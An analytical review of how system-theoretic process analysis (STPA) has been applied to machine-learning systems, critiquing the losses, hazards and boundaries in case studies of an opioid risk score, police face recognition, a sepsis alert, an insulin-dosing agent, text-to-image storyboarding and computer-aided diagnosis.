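The prescription study includes the people who act on the risk score in its system boundary, as well as the model that produces it. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same study, describes the control loops in words. The model gives each patient a risk score. The program also tracks the average score of each doctor's patients and how much opioid the doctor prescribes. Doctors who cross a threshold get a warning letter, and where state law requires it, the program later reports them to the police. Pharmacists have to consider the score before filling a prescription and may refuse to fill it. As in DeepSTPA, the developers are also controllers, through decisions such as which data to train on. The state is included through its laws and its rules for tracking prescriptions.

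Within this wide boundary, the doctor controls the patient's treatment and the program monitors the doctor, who can improve a poor record by dropping patients with high scores. The workshop version connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It suggests that analysts also examine each loop in reverse, asking how the person under control might influence the controller. This is a useful addition to STPA for systems that monitor people, who, unlike brakes, may change their behaviour to look better to the system.

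No single organisation controls everything inside this boundary. The vendor can change the model but not the state's reporting law, and a pharmacy chain can change its refusal policy but not the model. The analysts would therefore have to specify who is responsible for each requirement.

Some losses happen outside even this boundary. A patient who cannot get treatment may buy drugs illegally and die of an overdose, and nobody in the program controls the illegal market. Jatho and colleagues keep such losses on the list. They recommend either adding requirements that limit the effects of the loss or widening the boundary until the analysis can address the loss. Here the program can at least control the refusal that sent the patient to the illegal market. They left other cases as questions, such as whether an employer could use the score when hiring health workers, or whether a credit or hiring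 algorithm could take it as an input. For such cases, the workshop version proposes a scope statement warning that any use beyond the stated purpose needs its own STPA.

### Thirty losses reduced to five

The first list for the prescription score had about 30 possible losses, based partly on a published taxonomy of algorithmic harms. Jatho and colleagues merged them into five categories.

| Loss | Examples |
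|---|---|
| Death, injury or disability | Patient death; untreated pain |
| Disparity of benefit or harm | Some groups get worse treatment than others |
| Social or economic injury | Damage to reputation, work or family; privacy violations |
| Damage to quality of healthcare | Doctors abandon patients or lose their autonomy in clinical judgement |
| Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment | "Herding to Unsafe/Illicit Behavior"; more attention from the police |

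The shorter list is easier to work with, and it follows the handbook in leaving out causes. But the merging removed some useful detail. One entry on the first list noted that poor people may score higher because the method of payment affects the score. The final list includes this only as a disparity, which doesn't show a designer what to change. An analyst could add the detail back as a loss scenario in step four of STPA, but would have to remember to do so.

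The team similarly wrote a substantial first list of hazards in each analysis, then consolidated and refined it at each later step. They warn that long lists of hazards are easy to produce, and that a team needs constant reminders to include only the detail it needs to reason about control. The paper gives only the final lists, so readers can't see which hazards the team merged or why.

Eleven hazards remained for the prescription score: over-prescribing, under-prescribing, an inappropriately high score, an inappropriately low score, a leaked score, "Problematic/Biased Data", abandonment, failure to provide the most effective treatment, a patient who "gives up on medical system", excessive false positives, and excessive false negatives. A table links each hazard to the losses it could cause, and links the leaked score to all five.

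Some items on this list fail the handbook's tests for hazards. Biased data is a cause, and an excess of false positives describes one component rather than the whole system. Abandonment appears both as a hazard and as an example under the fourth loss, so the analysis does not separate the hazard from the loss there. Under-prescribing, abandonment and failure to provide the most effective treatment also overlap. A single hazard, such as "a patient who needs opioid treatment cannot get it through the health system", would cover most of what the three have in common without specifying the cause, which might be a wrong score, a doctor protecting their record or a pharmacist's refusal.

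### Face recognition and its 21 hazards

For face recognition, Jatho and colleagues divided the losses into two groups. Four are losses to society: loss of justice, public resources, opportunity for a population or demographic group, and privacy. The loss of privacy includes a "Surveillance State or Perception Thereof". Five are losses to individuals, such as physical harm, or a missed job or college place after a wrongful arrest. The team found two short lists easier to reason about than one long one.

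They did not manage to keep the hazards short. The final list has 21, about twice the handbook's limit, and the numbering runs to 22 because it skips number four, perhaps a trace of the merging. The entries fall roughly into these kinds:

| Kind of entry | Examples |
|---|---|
| State of an investigation | "Wrongful Warrant Issuance"; "Investigator Improper Confidence in Results" |
| Matching error | False match; different performance between demographic groups |
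| Database fault | "Mislabeled Photos in DB"; out-of-date images |
| Attack or misuse | Tampering with the stored photos; unauthorised surveillance |
| Human or organisational cause | "Operator Error / Training Deficiency"; no guidance on use |

Several of these hazards belong to a single sequence of events. A mislabelled photo can produce a false match, an investigator can trust the match too much, and a judge can then issue a warrant against the wrong person. Under the handbook's method, one of the later states would remain the hazard and the earlier ones would move to step four. Listing them all as hazards makes the links to losses less informative. Four of the 21 hazards, including operator error, are linked to all nine losses, so knowing that a decision could cause operator error doesn't help predict which loss would follow.

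### One chain, from a wrongful arrest to a requirement

Jatho and colleagues carry one example through almost the whole method. The losses are a loss of justice, a loss of opportunity and an individual's loss of confidence in the justice system. The hazard is that the investigator has improper confidence in the search results. The unsafe control action is that the developers, when framing the problem, do not provide measures of success that account for social and ethical impacts.

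In the loss scenario, the software returns someone who closely resembles the suspect, a witness wrongly confirms the match, and a court issues a warrant for an innocent person's arrest. The investigator has no reason to doubt the result because the accuracy figures that came with it do not show the system's weaknesses.

The paper does not write out the requirement at the end of this chain, but one can be derived by inverting the unsafe control action, as the handbook describes. The developers must define measures of success that count the harm of accusing an innocent person, and must do so before they choose any data. The scenario also suggests that each search result must come with the error rates an investigator needs to judge it. In its tables for later stages, the paper adds that the team should keep monitoring these measures after deployment and set thresholds for corrective action.

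One advantage of the method is that anyone who questions the requirement can trace it back to a loss. But the requirement is vague compared with the drone's 0.25 metres, because it doesn't specify how many false matches are acceptable. The paper explains why a general claim of accuracy is not enough. If a 99.9% accurate system were used on each of the about 5.4 million adults in New York City, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. A police search is a little different because it compares one photo with a whole database, so the number of wrong candidates depends on the database size and the match threshold.

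The tables list this threshold as a control action and give missed matches as the result of setting it too low. That is correct if the threshold is the largest difference allowed between two faces, but backwards if it is the smallest similarity required, so a developer would need to be careful with this entry.

All 32 unsafe control actions in the face recognition study belong to the developers, although the control structure also has an operational side. No row covers an investigator who asks for a warrant based on a match alone, which is the last point at which the police could have stopped the chain of events. That missing row may be the most useful one for a police force that buys the software, because the force can't change the vendor's measures of success but can require independent evidence before an arrest.

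The team also changed step three to cover development decisions. Instead of asking whether a command stops too soon or lasts too long, they asked whether there was too little or too much of something, such as data. The workshop version reports that questions about timing were not useful for development decisions, but the face recognition tables include timing again, and they class defining the problem after building the model as too late.

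### Drug diversion and overdose deaths

The prescription study's main finding is a mismatch between what the model optimises and what the program is for. Many people called for risk scores to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses. According to Jatho and colleagues, the model's target is instead to minimise drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use in ways the prescriber did not intend. Using this target assumes that less diversion will save lives. The control loops suggest that overdoses could rise while diversion falls, if a high score leads a doctor or pharmacist to refuse treatment and the patient turns to illegal drugs without medical oversight.

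Step one of STPA is well suited to finding such a mismatch, because the analyst has to write down the system's purpose and the losses before looking at the model. Jatho and colleagues say that STPA raised the problem in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to find it. That comparison is too generous to STPA, because the team had read the earlier research, and the workshop version presents the score as a case whose social and ethical risks were already known. The study therefore shows that STPA can fit a known problem into a systematic analysis, but it is weaker evidence that a team without that reading would have found the problem.

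The table of unsafe control actions also omits the mismatch. Its entry for defining the objective function, the quantity that training tries to optimise, lists only hazard numbers, covering every hazard except the leaked score. The entry gives no context, though the handbook requires one, so it would apply equally to a vendor who chose a perfect objective function.

It is less certain than the paper suggests that the model targets diversion. Training a predictive model minimises its errors in predicting a recorded outcome, not diversion itself, and that outcome could be overdose. The state manuals that the team consulted describe key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", and the workshop version describes a score for abuse, overdose and diversion together. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* describes NarxCare's model as intended to predict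 adverse opioid-related outcomes.

There is still reason to suspect a mismatch. *Predicting Drug Diversion* recounts that prescription monitoring began as a set of law-enforcement tools, and police would see the use of many doctors and pharmacies as a sign that someone was collecting drugs to sell. A model could predict overdoses from this pattern and still lead doctors to treat patients as suspects. The finding is therefore more convincing about the program as a whole, including what people do with a high score, than about the model's objective function.

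Jatho and colleagues support their argument with national trends. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell markedly as every state adopted a monitoring program, while the overall rate of overdose deaths rose. These trends do not show that the programs caused either change. Prescribing may also have fallen because of federal guidelines issued in 2016. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* reports that these guidelines led to blanket restrictions on opioids for new patients and to concern about untreated pain. Deaths could also have risen because the illegal supply became more dangerous. The trends concern monitoring programs in general, whereas the study is about a machine-learning score that the team could confirm in only 27 jurisdictions. Comparing states that adopted the score at different times would be a better test, though other policies that changed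 in the same years could still distort it.

The workshop version treated the same figures more carefully, saying in a footnote that they at least did not refute the possibility that the programs increase deaths. By 2023 the caveat was gone, and the trends were presented as support for the conclusion. The analysis did not need that support. STPA works from the worst case, so a plausible route from being refused a prescription to using illegal drugs is enough to justify a safety constraint, whatever happened to the national death rate.

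### Working without the model

Jatho and colleagues had no direct access to either system or its data. For the prescription score, they used operating manuals, pharmacy workflows, state and legal references, training documents and research that had rebuilt similar models. For face recognition, they used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and the documentation for an open-source programming interface. They judged these sources sufficient because STPA works from the top down. This reasoning is convincing for step one, since a list of losses depends on what people value and what the system is for. Manuals and laws can also supply much of the control structure.

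Documents did not supply everything the analysis needed. The workshop version's notes on the control loops still contain open questions, such as how pharmacists are audited, and the list of data that feeds the score ends in a question mark. A state official or a pharmacist could probably have filled these gaps, which have nothing to do with the opacity of machine learning.

Without the vendor's cooperation, the team also could not check which outcome the model learned to predict, how it weighs each input, how its errors differ between groups of patients, or which of the listed development decisions the vendor had got wrong. Treating developers as controllers moves the analysis from an unreadable network to human decisions, but the team could not see the vendor's decisions either. The tables therefore list mistakes that such developers might make, and the study provides no evidence that this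 vendor made them.

The team took its error rates from the economist Angela Kilby, who had built models from the same kinds of data. Only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores were true positives, and they made up 37% of all the patients who needed the intervention. In a population of 100,000, the model would therefore flag 1,000 people, about 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 187 of the 297 people it was meant to find. Jatho and colleagues conclude that analysts of systems used on this scale should consider how often a hazardous state occurs, which is not normally part of STPA.

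These rates are for Kilby's reconstruction, and the commercial product could do better or worse. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, a later attempt to approximate NarxCare's score from its documentation, had the same limitation. Its researchers had to choose which outcomes to predict, and they used treatment for opioid addiction in one data set and a broader group of opioid-related medical events in the other. Such a reconstruction can test how well the published inputs predict an outcome, but it cannot show which outcome the vendor chose, and the argument about diversion depends on that choice.

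### The teams and their limits

Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analysed the prescription score, in what Jatho and colleagues call a two-week sprint in the workshop version. Four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert analysed face recognition, and four people took part in both studies. Jatho and colleagues say that the results depend much more on the team's experts than they would in a conventional safety analysis, and that the sociologist's contribution helped both studies. They also report spending a lot of time on competing levels of abstraction. For the prescription score, they looked for unsafe control actions in only two of the seven main control loops they identified. Their tables have no row for the reports on doctors' average scores, although they argue that these reports pressure doctors to refuse care.

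Neither team, as described, included a doctor, pharmacist, patient, police investigator or defence lawyer. The paper calls its losses "stakeholder-defined", and the workshop version names patients as the primary stakeholders, but researchers wrote the losses for them, drawing on published work on algorithmic harm. The researchers may well have chosen the right losses. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, describes a patient who loses her medication and becomes bedridden, unable to work and suicidal, and argues that such harm probably falls hardest on women, racial minorities and poor patients. But the five categories of loss are unranked, and patients might have weighed them differently.

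Jatho and colleagues also set out to learn whether STPA can identify such harms "effectively and repeatably". The two case studies are reasonable evidence that it can organise them, but they can't show whether it does so repeatably, because each system was analysed only once and the teams shared most of their members. Separate teams would have to analyse the same system and compare their lists, and their employers would have to give them the time. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), interviews with 30 industry practitioners suggested that STPA could give structure to work on social and ethical risk, but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine-learning industry.

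## Sepsis alerts, insulin dosing and text-to-image storyboarding

Shalaleh Rismani, first author on that interview study, later worked with Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon on *From Silos to Systems*, which applies STPA to a sepsis alert, an insulin-dosing system and a text-to-image tool. The three systems differ in model type, setting and how people use them. From this work they wrote PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a step-by-step guide for people without training in system safety. The image tool is the hardest of the three to analyse because people ask it for almost anything, while the sepsis alert and the insulin system each have one job, so an analyst can ask what happens when that job goes wrong.

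### Three systems and nine boundaries

The sepsis alert is under development in the Netherlands for physicians who treat preterm infants. It uses linear regression, a weighted sum of its inputs, to estimate an infant's risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection that sets in some days after birth. It is meant to warn the physician before anyone suspects an infection. The insulin system is an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes, in which a reinforcement-learning agent sets the dose and a pump delivers it. In the third case, artists type descriptions into a text-to-image model and use the pictures in storyboards, the sequences of sketches filmmakers use to plan a video.

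Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each one. For the sepsis alert and the image tool, one boundary encloses the collection and processing of data, another the development of the model, and another its use. The insulin analysis instead begins with the development of the model, and its other two boundaries both seem to concern the device in operation. The example from one is a pump that fails to release enough insulin, and the example from the other is an agent and pump that set the dose together. They do not treat three as a rule, and say analysts should draw as many boundaries as they need to cover the points where somebody has control over something that matters to the losses.

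Splitting a system this way changes what "the system" means. In the data boundary of the sepsis case, the controllers are the data collection team, the data processing team and the manager of the hospital's database, and they control a dataset. A hazard there is therefore a state of the dataset, which can arise well before any infant is in danger. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon answer that the boundaries share control actions and feedback, so an analyst can trace a hazard in one boundary to a loss in another. That is reasonable, but their hazards for data and development are further removed from the loss than the handbook's example of aircraft flying too close together.

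The evidence for the cases is uneven. For the two medical systems, the team relied mainly on public documents and asked specialists when something was unclear. For storyboarding, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who build or evaluate text-to-image models. *From Silos to Systems* appeared in October 2024, but the research ran from September 2022 to December 2023, when text-to-image tools had only recently reached the public.

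### Three kinds of loss

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon label every loss as safety-critical, performance-related or sociotechnical. The table sorts their 14 losses under those labels.

| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Loss of life or injury to the infants | Loss of time; loss of reputation or credibility for the physician in charge | Loss of patient privacy |
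| Insulin dosing | Loss of life or injury to the patient | Loss of efficiency; loss of money | Loss of quality of life (comfort and autonomy) |
| Storyboarding | None | Loss of efficiency; loss of quality; loss of reputation | Loss of creativity; loss of diversity; loss of accessibility |

Safety-critical losses are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment, which safety engineers have traditionally listed. Performance-related losses occur when the system performs worse than people expected, or when a person or organisation loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are the remaining harms to individuals and groups, such as a breach of privacy.

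The *STPA Handbook* already allowed all of this, and its example losses include loss of customer satisfaction and loss of sensitive information. PHASE mainly changes what the analyst thinks to ask. It recommends building the list of losses from published classifications of harm, industry regulations and research with affected communities. This is sensible, since engineers working without these sources would probably list only deaths and injuries.

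Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also set a lower threshold for a loss than the handbook does. They say a loss occurs when a stakeholder's value is "disregarded or violated", whereas under the handbook's definition, the outcome must be unacceptable. A physician who spends ten minutes on a false alarm has lost time, but would probably accept that if the alert sometimes saves an infant. The published list includes the physician's time and credibility along with the infant's life but doesn't rank them, so it doesn't help a developer decide how many false alarms are tolerable.

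The labels don't suit loss of reputation well. If someone uses an image generator to make a degrading picture of a real person, the damage to that person's reputation would be labelled performance-related, as slow software is. No later step of STPA depends on the label, so the mistake does little harm unless a team uses the labels to set priorities.

The loss of autonomy in the insulin case is hard to turn into a hazard because an artificial pancreas exists to make dosing decisions for the patient. "The agent sets the dose without the patient" describes the device's normal operation, which the handbook does not count as a hazard. "The patient cannot pause or override the dosing" would be a better hazard, because the designers could prevent it and still have an artificial pancreas.

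### Four hazards against the handbook's tests

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon define hazards as system states or conditions that could be a potential source of harm. The handbook's three tests are stricter. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, it must lead to a loss in some worst case, and it must be preventable. Almost any cause of trouble is a potential source of harm, so the looser definition allows causes to be listed as hazards.

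"Clinician misdiagnoses the patient", from the sepsis case, shows this most clearly. It passes two of the tests, because a missed infection can kill and everyone wants to prevent it. But it describes an error by one part of the system, much like the handbook's distracted operator. It also misses infants who are harmed after a correct diagnosis, for example because the antibiotics arrive late. A hazard such as "an infant with sepsis goes untreated for more than a set number of hours" would cover wrong diagnoses, late diagnoses and unnoticed alarms, and a hospital could measure it. The analysis would also need a second hazard for infants treated for an infection they do not have.

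Another hazard from the development of the same alert is that the system creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements. If the system is the process of building a model, then a model that falls short is a state of that whole system, and the team explains how it could lead to a loss by degrading the warnings and, in extreme cases, contributing to a death. However, the handbook warns against defining hazards as deviations from a specified function, because the specification may itself be wrong. Suppose that 5 infants in every 100 develop sepsis and the requirement is 95% accuracy. A model that never raises an alarm is right about the other 95, so it meets the requirement while missing every case, and the hazard as worded does not cover it. The developers need a limit on the share of sepsis cases the alert may miss, and they are more likely to set one if they start from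 the infant whose sepsis goes untreated.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also list as a hazard a model or output that "is not interpretable", meaning that people can't understand how it reached its result. They place this hazard in the development of the sepsis alert and link it to the loss of the infant's life and of the physician's credibility. It meets the worst-case test, which only requires some environment in which a loss follows, because a physician might act on a wrong alarm without being able to question it. It does no damage alone, since a physician who follows a correct alarm does the right thing even without an explanation.

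Whether interpretability passes the remaining test depends on the model. For the sepsis alert, developers can prevent the hazard, since the weights of a linear regression can be read and the screen could show which measurements raised the estimate. Oddly, the team's example of this hazard comes from the most readable of their three models. The hazard would fail the test for the image generator, because nobody has built a text-to-image model of comparable quality whose inner workings people can read. For now, opacity is a condition that system must be in to do its job, like an aircraft being in the air. "Not interpretable" is also unclear about who must be able to interpret the model. A list of weights may be enough for a statistician but explain very little to a physician on a night shift. The hospital could check a more specific version, such as "an alarm reaches the physician without the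 measurements that triggered it".

One hazard in the storyboarding case is a video that spreads false or harmful content. It is better than the other three hazards in that it blames no component and people inside the system boundary can act on it. The artist chooses the prompts, filters screen them, and somebody decides whether to publish. However, the word "false" is too broad, because it also covers fiction, which storyboards often depict. The analyst wants to prevent videos whose viewers take invented events for real ones, and the hazard should be worded that way.

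### A boundary around what people control

Opacity affected the boundaries of the analysis as well as the list of hazards. Developers choose the training data, the architecture and the measures of success, but not what the model learns. Stakeholders repeatedly told Rismani, Dobbe and Moon that they could see and control little of a model's latent representations, the internal patterns of numbers that encode what it has learned. A boundary drawn tightly around the model would contain few things that anyone could act on, so the team drew boundaries around the work of developing and using it.

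Most of the controllers in their diagrams are therefore people and teams. In the image case, the model developers might set a filter's threshold too leniently. A responsible-AI analyst, whose job is to look for social and ethical problems, sends safety requirements for the dataset to product managers, who pass them on to data scientists. The data scientists send no feedback to the analyst, so the analyst never learns whether the finished dataset met the requirements. This can be fixed without anyone understanding the network. In another loss scenario, which is more awkward for a company, the analyst does not get enough time to review the dataset before the launch date.

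Machines are sometimes controllers too. The insulin agent and its pump control the patient's dose. The sepsis alert nominally only gives advice, but if a hospital requires physicians to use it, it begins to constrain their decisions, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then treat it as a controller. Under PHASE, analysts let a component's role change with the setting, so the same alert could appear at different levels in the diagrams of two hospitals. This is a practical addition to the handbook's fixed hierarchy.

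Their reasoning conflates seeing into a model with controlling it. Developers can steer a model they cannot interpret by changing its training data or training it further on selected examples, and PHASE's own diagrams include such actions. The insulin agent's policy, learned by trial and error, may be just as hard to interpret as an image model, but the team found it easy to draw a boundary around the agent's operation because it was clear who decided the dose. The harm from an image generator depends on what someone asks for and what they do with the picture, so its open-ended uses may explain the difficulty at least as well as its opacity does.

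This approach also has the drawback of treating the model as a single box. DeepSTPA's layers and Kou and colleagues' modules at least give an analyst somewhere to look when a model errs, whereas PHASE can trace a bad output only to the people and data around the model. PHASE instead offers a class of loss scenario in which the model's abilities change through retraining, updates or new uses, but the safeguards stay the same. Analysts can ask when somebody last checked a safeguard against the current version of the model without seeing inside it.

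### From a general image model to one filmmaker

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues had already applied STPA to text-to-image tools in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), and the six storyboarding losses of 2024 repeat theirs word for word. Four of the six people on the 2023 team worked at Google Research. The team studied the kind of public demo in which anyone can type a prompt, rather than a particular product, and assumed that it consists of a text-to-image model with one filter for prompts and another for finished images. For preparing the training data, they used steps Google had published for its Parti model, such as removing sensitive records, non-English text and adult images.

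The losses are based on the values of a much narrower group than the people who might use such a demo. The 15 artists lived in six countries, and all had worked professionally in the arts for at least a year and had used text-to-image models. When the organisers asked which values they cared about most, the artists mentioned creativity, a diverse audience, access to artistic media, efficiency, and their reputation and identity. The developers and evaluators wanted efficient systems, good images that suit the prompt, a diverse set of users, and protection for the reputation of their team and company. The researchers used these values to formulate the six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

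They narrowed the demo's use case again by assuming a filmmaker who is making a video for a client and uses the demo to produce storyboard images that the client can comment on.

These choices made some problems easy to see. Strict filters can keep out offensive pictures, but a filter that blocks too much limits an artist's creativity and access, so Rismani and colleagues considered both blocking too much and blocking too little. They found that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. Many new words begin among marginalised groups, so a model that has never seen them would serve artists from those groups badly. Including the filmmaker also brought a client into the analysis, and the client can supply requirements too late or make them too restrictive.

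The six losses leave out many other people. None covers someone who appears in a fake sexual image, although Rismani and colleagues mention such images and their effects on mental health. Only the loss of reputation comes close, and it is based on what artists and developers said about their own reputations. The study also reports artists' complaints about the use of their pictures as training data and about their livelihoods, but no loss concerns consent or income, and the boundary for data begins after the source material has been collected. The organisers did ask the artists who might be harmed by a finished piece, but the losses came from what the participants valued, and people who had never used the tool did not take part.

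The viewer's absence is the most surprising, because Rismani and colleagues name the public as a key stakeholder in the filmmaker's case. They link the hazard of a video that spreads false and harmful information to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. By 2024 only the links to quality and reputation remained. Under either list, if a viewer believes a false health claim in the video and falls ill, the recorded loss is closer to the filmmaker's embarrassment than to the viewer's illness.

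The assumption that the user is a filmmaker also puts unusually many steps before such a harm. A storyboard is normally a working document between an artist and a client, and the public sees only the finished video, so several people have a chance to stop a false claim. The analysis does not cover someone who uses the same demo to generate a fake news photograph and posts it a minute later, with no client involved.

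*From Silos to Systems* defends the narrow boundary. A general-purpose image platform has open-ended uses, and a boundary around "use of the demo" would be too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. The team therefore drew it around producing and publishing one specific output, where they could point to the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This is a good argument about hazards, but it does not justify the short list of losses. The *STPA Handbook* allows losses that the designer only partly controls, so the team could have kept the filmmaker example and still listed harm to viewers, to people in the pictures and to artists in the training data.

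### The nine hazards of the 2023 study

Rismani and colleagues kept the same six losses throughout but wrote three new hazards for each of three stages, because the system's goal changes from stage to stage.

| Stage | Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Training dataset contains low-quality text-image pairs | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Data processing | Training dataset contains harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation |
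| Data processing | Training dataset is not diverse in representation | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |
| Integration into a demo | Image does not match the prompt | Creativity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Integration into a demo | System cannot generate an image | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |
| Integration into a demo | System generates an unsafe image, meaning one with adult content | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
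| Use by the filmmaker | Artist cannot create a video | Creativity, accessibility, reputation |
| Use by the filmmaker | Artist cannot create a video that meets the client's requirements | Creativity, accessibility, quality, reputation |
| Use by the filmmaker | Video disseminates false and harmful information | Diversity, accessibility, quality, reputation |

The stages form a chain in which poor text-image pairs can produce a model whose images do not match the prompt, and such images can leave the artist without a video the client will accept. Jatho and colleagues put a similar chain for face recognition into one list of 21 hazards. The division into stages is worth having because separate boundaries keep the lists short and show which team could act at each point, even though the data-stage hazards are causes from the artist's perspective.

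The links from hazards to losses are less informative. All nine hazards lead to a loss of reputation and eight lead to a loss of accessibility, so knowing that a decision affects reputation hardly helps identify the hazard. "Reputation" also covers both the company and the artist, whose interests can conflict. A company protects its reputation by blocking doubtful prompts, but an artist who needs one of those prompts may deliver late and look unreliable. The hazard that an artist cannot create a video is not linked to a loss of efficiency, though it is hard to believe there would be none.

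"System cannot generate an image" resembles an example the handbook accepts, a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. But it also describes a filter that correctly refuses to produce abusive material, so it conflicts with the hazard below it. "System refuses a prompt that its content rules allow" would fix the wording, but a practical conflict would remain, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmful pictures and more innocent ones. *From Silos to Systems* describes a filter's quality by how often it lets harmful pictures through and how often it blocks innocent ones. To choose a threshold, a developer also has to know how much worse one error is than the other, which an unranked list of losses doesn't show.

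"Unsafe image", by contrast, is defined too narrowly. The handbook rules out the word "unsafe", and Rismani and colleagues make it specific only by limiting it to adult content. That leaves out gore, fraud and racist caricature, although their discussion of failing filters mentions demeaning stereotypes. Their wording on false information is also narrow, since it covers only videos that are both false and harmful. The later paper's wording covers false or harmful content, which would include a harmful video that is entirely true.

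The hazards are hard to trace through the study's later steps. The study lists three hazards for the filmmaker, but its tables of unsafe control actions for that stage have four hazard columns. The unsafe control action concerning misinformation is marked only in the fourth, which the text never defines. The appendix also prints the same eight rows twice, once as the full list for data processing and once as the list for integration, though the researchers report finding 22 and 16 entries at those stages. These faults are minor in themselves, since the researchers present the work as an illustration and not as a complete STPA, but they make it impossible to check how well the hazards organised the search.

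Unlike most of its predecessors, the 2023 study used a second method alongside STPA, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). FMEA lists the ways each step of a process can fail, then multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for how severe, how likely and how hard to detect each failure is. Inadequate filtering of sensitive data scored 315 out of a possible 1,000, while a complete failure to filter it scored 80 because the researchers thought it less likely and easier to notice.

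Both methods produced 47 entries across the three stages, and both found the filter that removes new English words. At the data stage, only STPA found problems between teams, such as the responsible machine-learning team handing over its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build them in. At the integration stage, it also found that the product team tunes the model without seeing what the image filter has caught. These findings support the idea that STPA finds coordination problems that a step-by-step method overlooks, but the support is modest because Rismani led both analyses from the same notes, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and ideas from one could have influenced the other.

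### Limits of the cases and the guide

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that losses and hazards do not generalise from one AI system to another, so they need to be defined separately for each system. Their three cases provide little evidence about whether similar systems could share hazards, because the team chose cases that differed from each other.

The claim that beginners can use PHASE has even less evidence behind it. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording. Nobody has yet tested whether people who follow the guide write sounder hazards than people who follow the handbook. In Thomas and Young's audit, a capable team without formal training left out most of the method, which is a reason for caution.

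The researchers also acknowledge that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a pump better than an artist and a client developing an idea together. They note that analysts' own values shape the result, that all the researchers and the specialists they consulted were based in the Global North, and that nobody in the 2023 study had ten years of experience in safety engineering. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon warn that a company could use a careless analysis to justify a bad design or to reassure outsiders.

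They also note that none of their systems is agentic, meaning able to pursue goals with little supervision. They expect that mapping who controls what would still help with agentic systems, if only by showing what nobody controls.

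## Computer-aided diagnosis and the clinician who relies on it

Software for computer-aided diagnosis analyses medical data, often an image, and suggests what the patient has. As with the sepsis alert, a physician decides whether to follow the advice, and may accept a wrong suggestion or dismiss a right one. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) devoted an entire STPA to this relationship in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. To guard against model opacity, they proposed showing the clinician several explanations of each diagnosis and measuring whether the explanations agree.

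### A boundary around two parties

The team's test case is skin cancer, though the analysis is not specific to any disease. The team uses AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that newer designs have long surpassed, to sort magnified photographs of skin into harmless moles and melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

Hagiwara and colleagues put the clinician, the diagnostic software and its explanation module at the centre of their control structure. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear in dotted lines, as context. The team also excludes poor data and algorithm failures, though not entirely consistently. One of the 12 unsafe control actions is that the software gives an incorrect or misleading diagnosis, and "algorithmic limitations" is one of the four areas into which the team sorts its 22 loss scenarios. The team then sets that area aside to concentrate on the interface and on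 trust. A study of over-reliance needs some wrong outputs for the clinician to rely on, but the team says little about who should reduce them.

The paper describes assumptions as part of step one but lists none. The analysis depends on at least one assumption, that a clinician makes the final decision in every case. The paper's background section supports this by saying that current regulations require a professional to verify the diagnosis before the patient hears it, but clinicians in a busy clinic may not always do so.

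*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied STPA to decision-support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and looked well beyond the clinician. The software follows written rules, so it isn't machine learning, but a learned system could have the same organisational problems. Three or four people managed thousands of rules, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a rule stayed useful after its release. An analysis limited to the clinician and the software can't find gaps of this kind. That boundary also fits poorly with Hagiwara and colleagues' own recommendations, which are mostly for interface designers, who are absent from the control structure.

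### Hazards one step too early

The study lists four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of clinician trust in the system, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. It links five hazards to them.

| Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|
| Clinician relies too heavily on the system (automation bias) | Patient harm, treatment decisions, trust |
| Algorithm aversion bias, meaning that the clinician disregards the software's advice | Patient harm, treatment decisions, diagnoses |
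| Inconsistent or unclear explanations | Treatment decisions, trust, diagnoses |
| Communication breakdown between clinician and system | All four |
| Misalignment between the clinician's understanding and the system's output | All four |

An inaccurate diagnosis would fit better among the hazards. Because the team listed it as a loss, their hazards became the reasons for a misdiagnosis. Over-reliance is a state of one person, not of the system. It also does no harm when the software is right, and "too heavily" doesn't specify how much reliance is too much.

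*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Its STPA instead lists over-trust and automation bias among the causes of unsafe control actions, which is where the handbook's method would put them, in step four.

The study also links over-reliance to a loss of trust but, strangely, not to inaccurate diagnoses, although accepting a wrong output is the most direct route to a wrong diagnosis. Loss of trust is a doubtful entry, since a clinician who stops trusting an inaccurate system is protecting patients. The study's later guidelines are better on this point because they recommend "calibrated" trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability.

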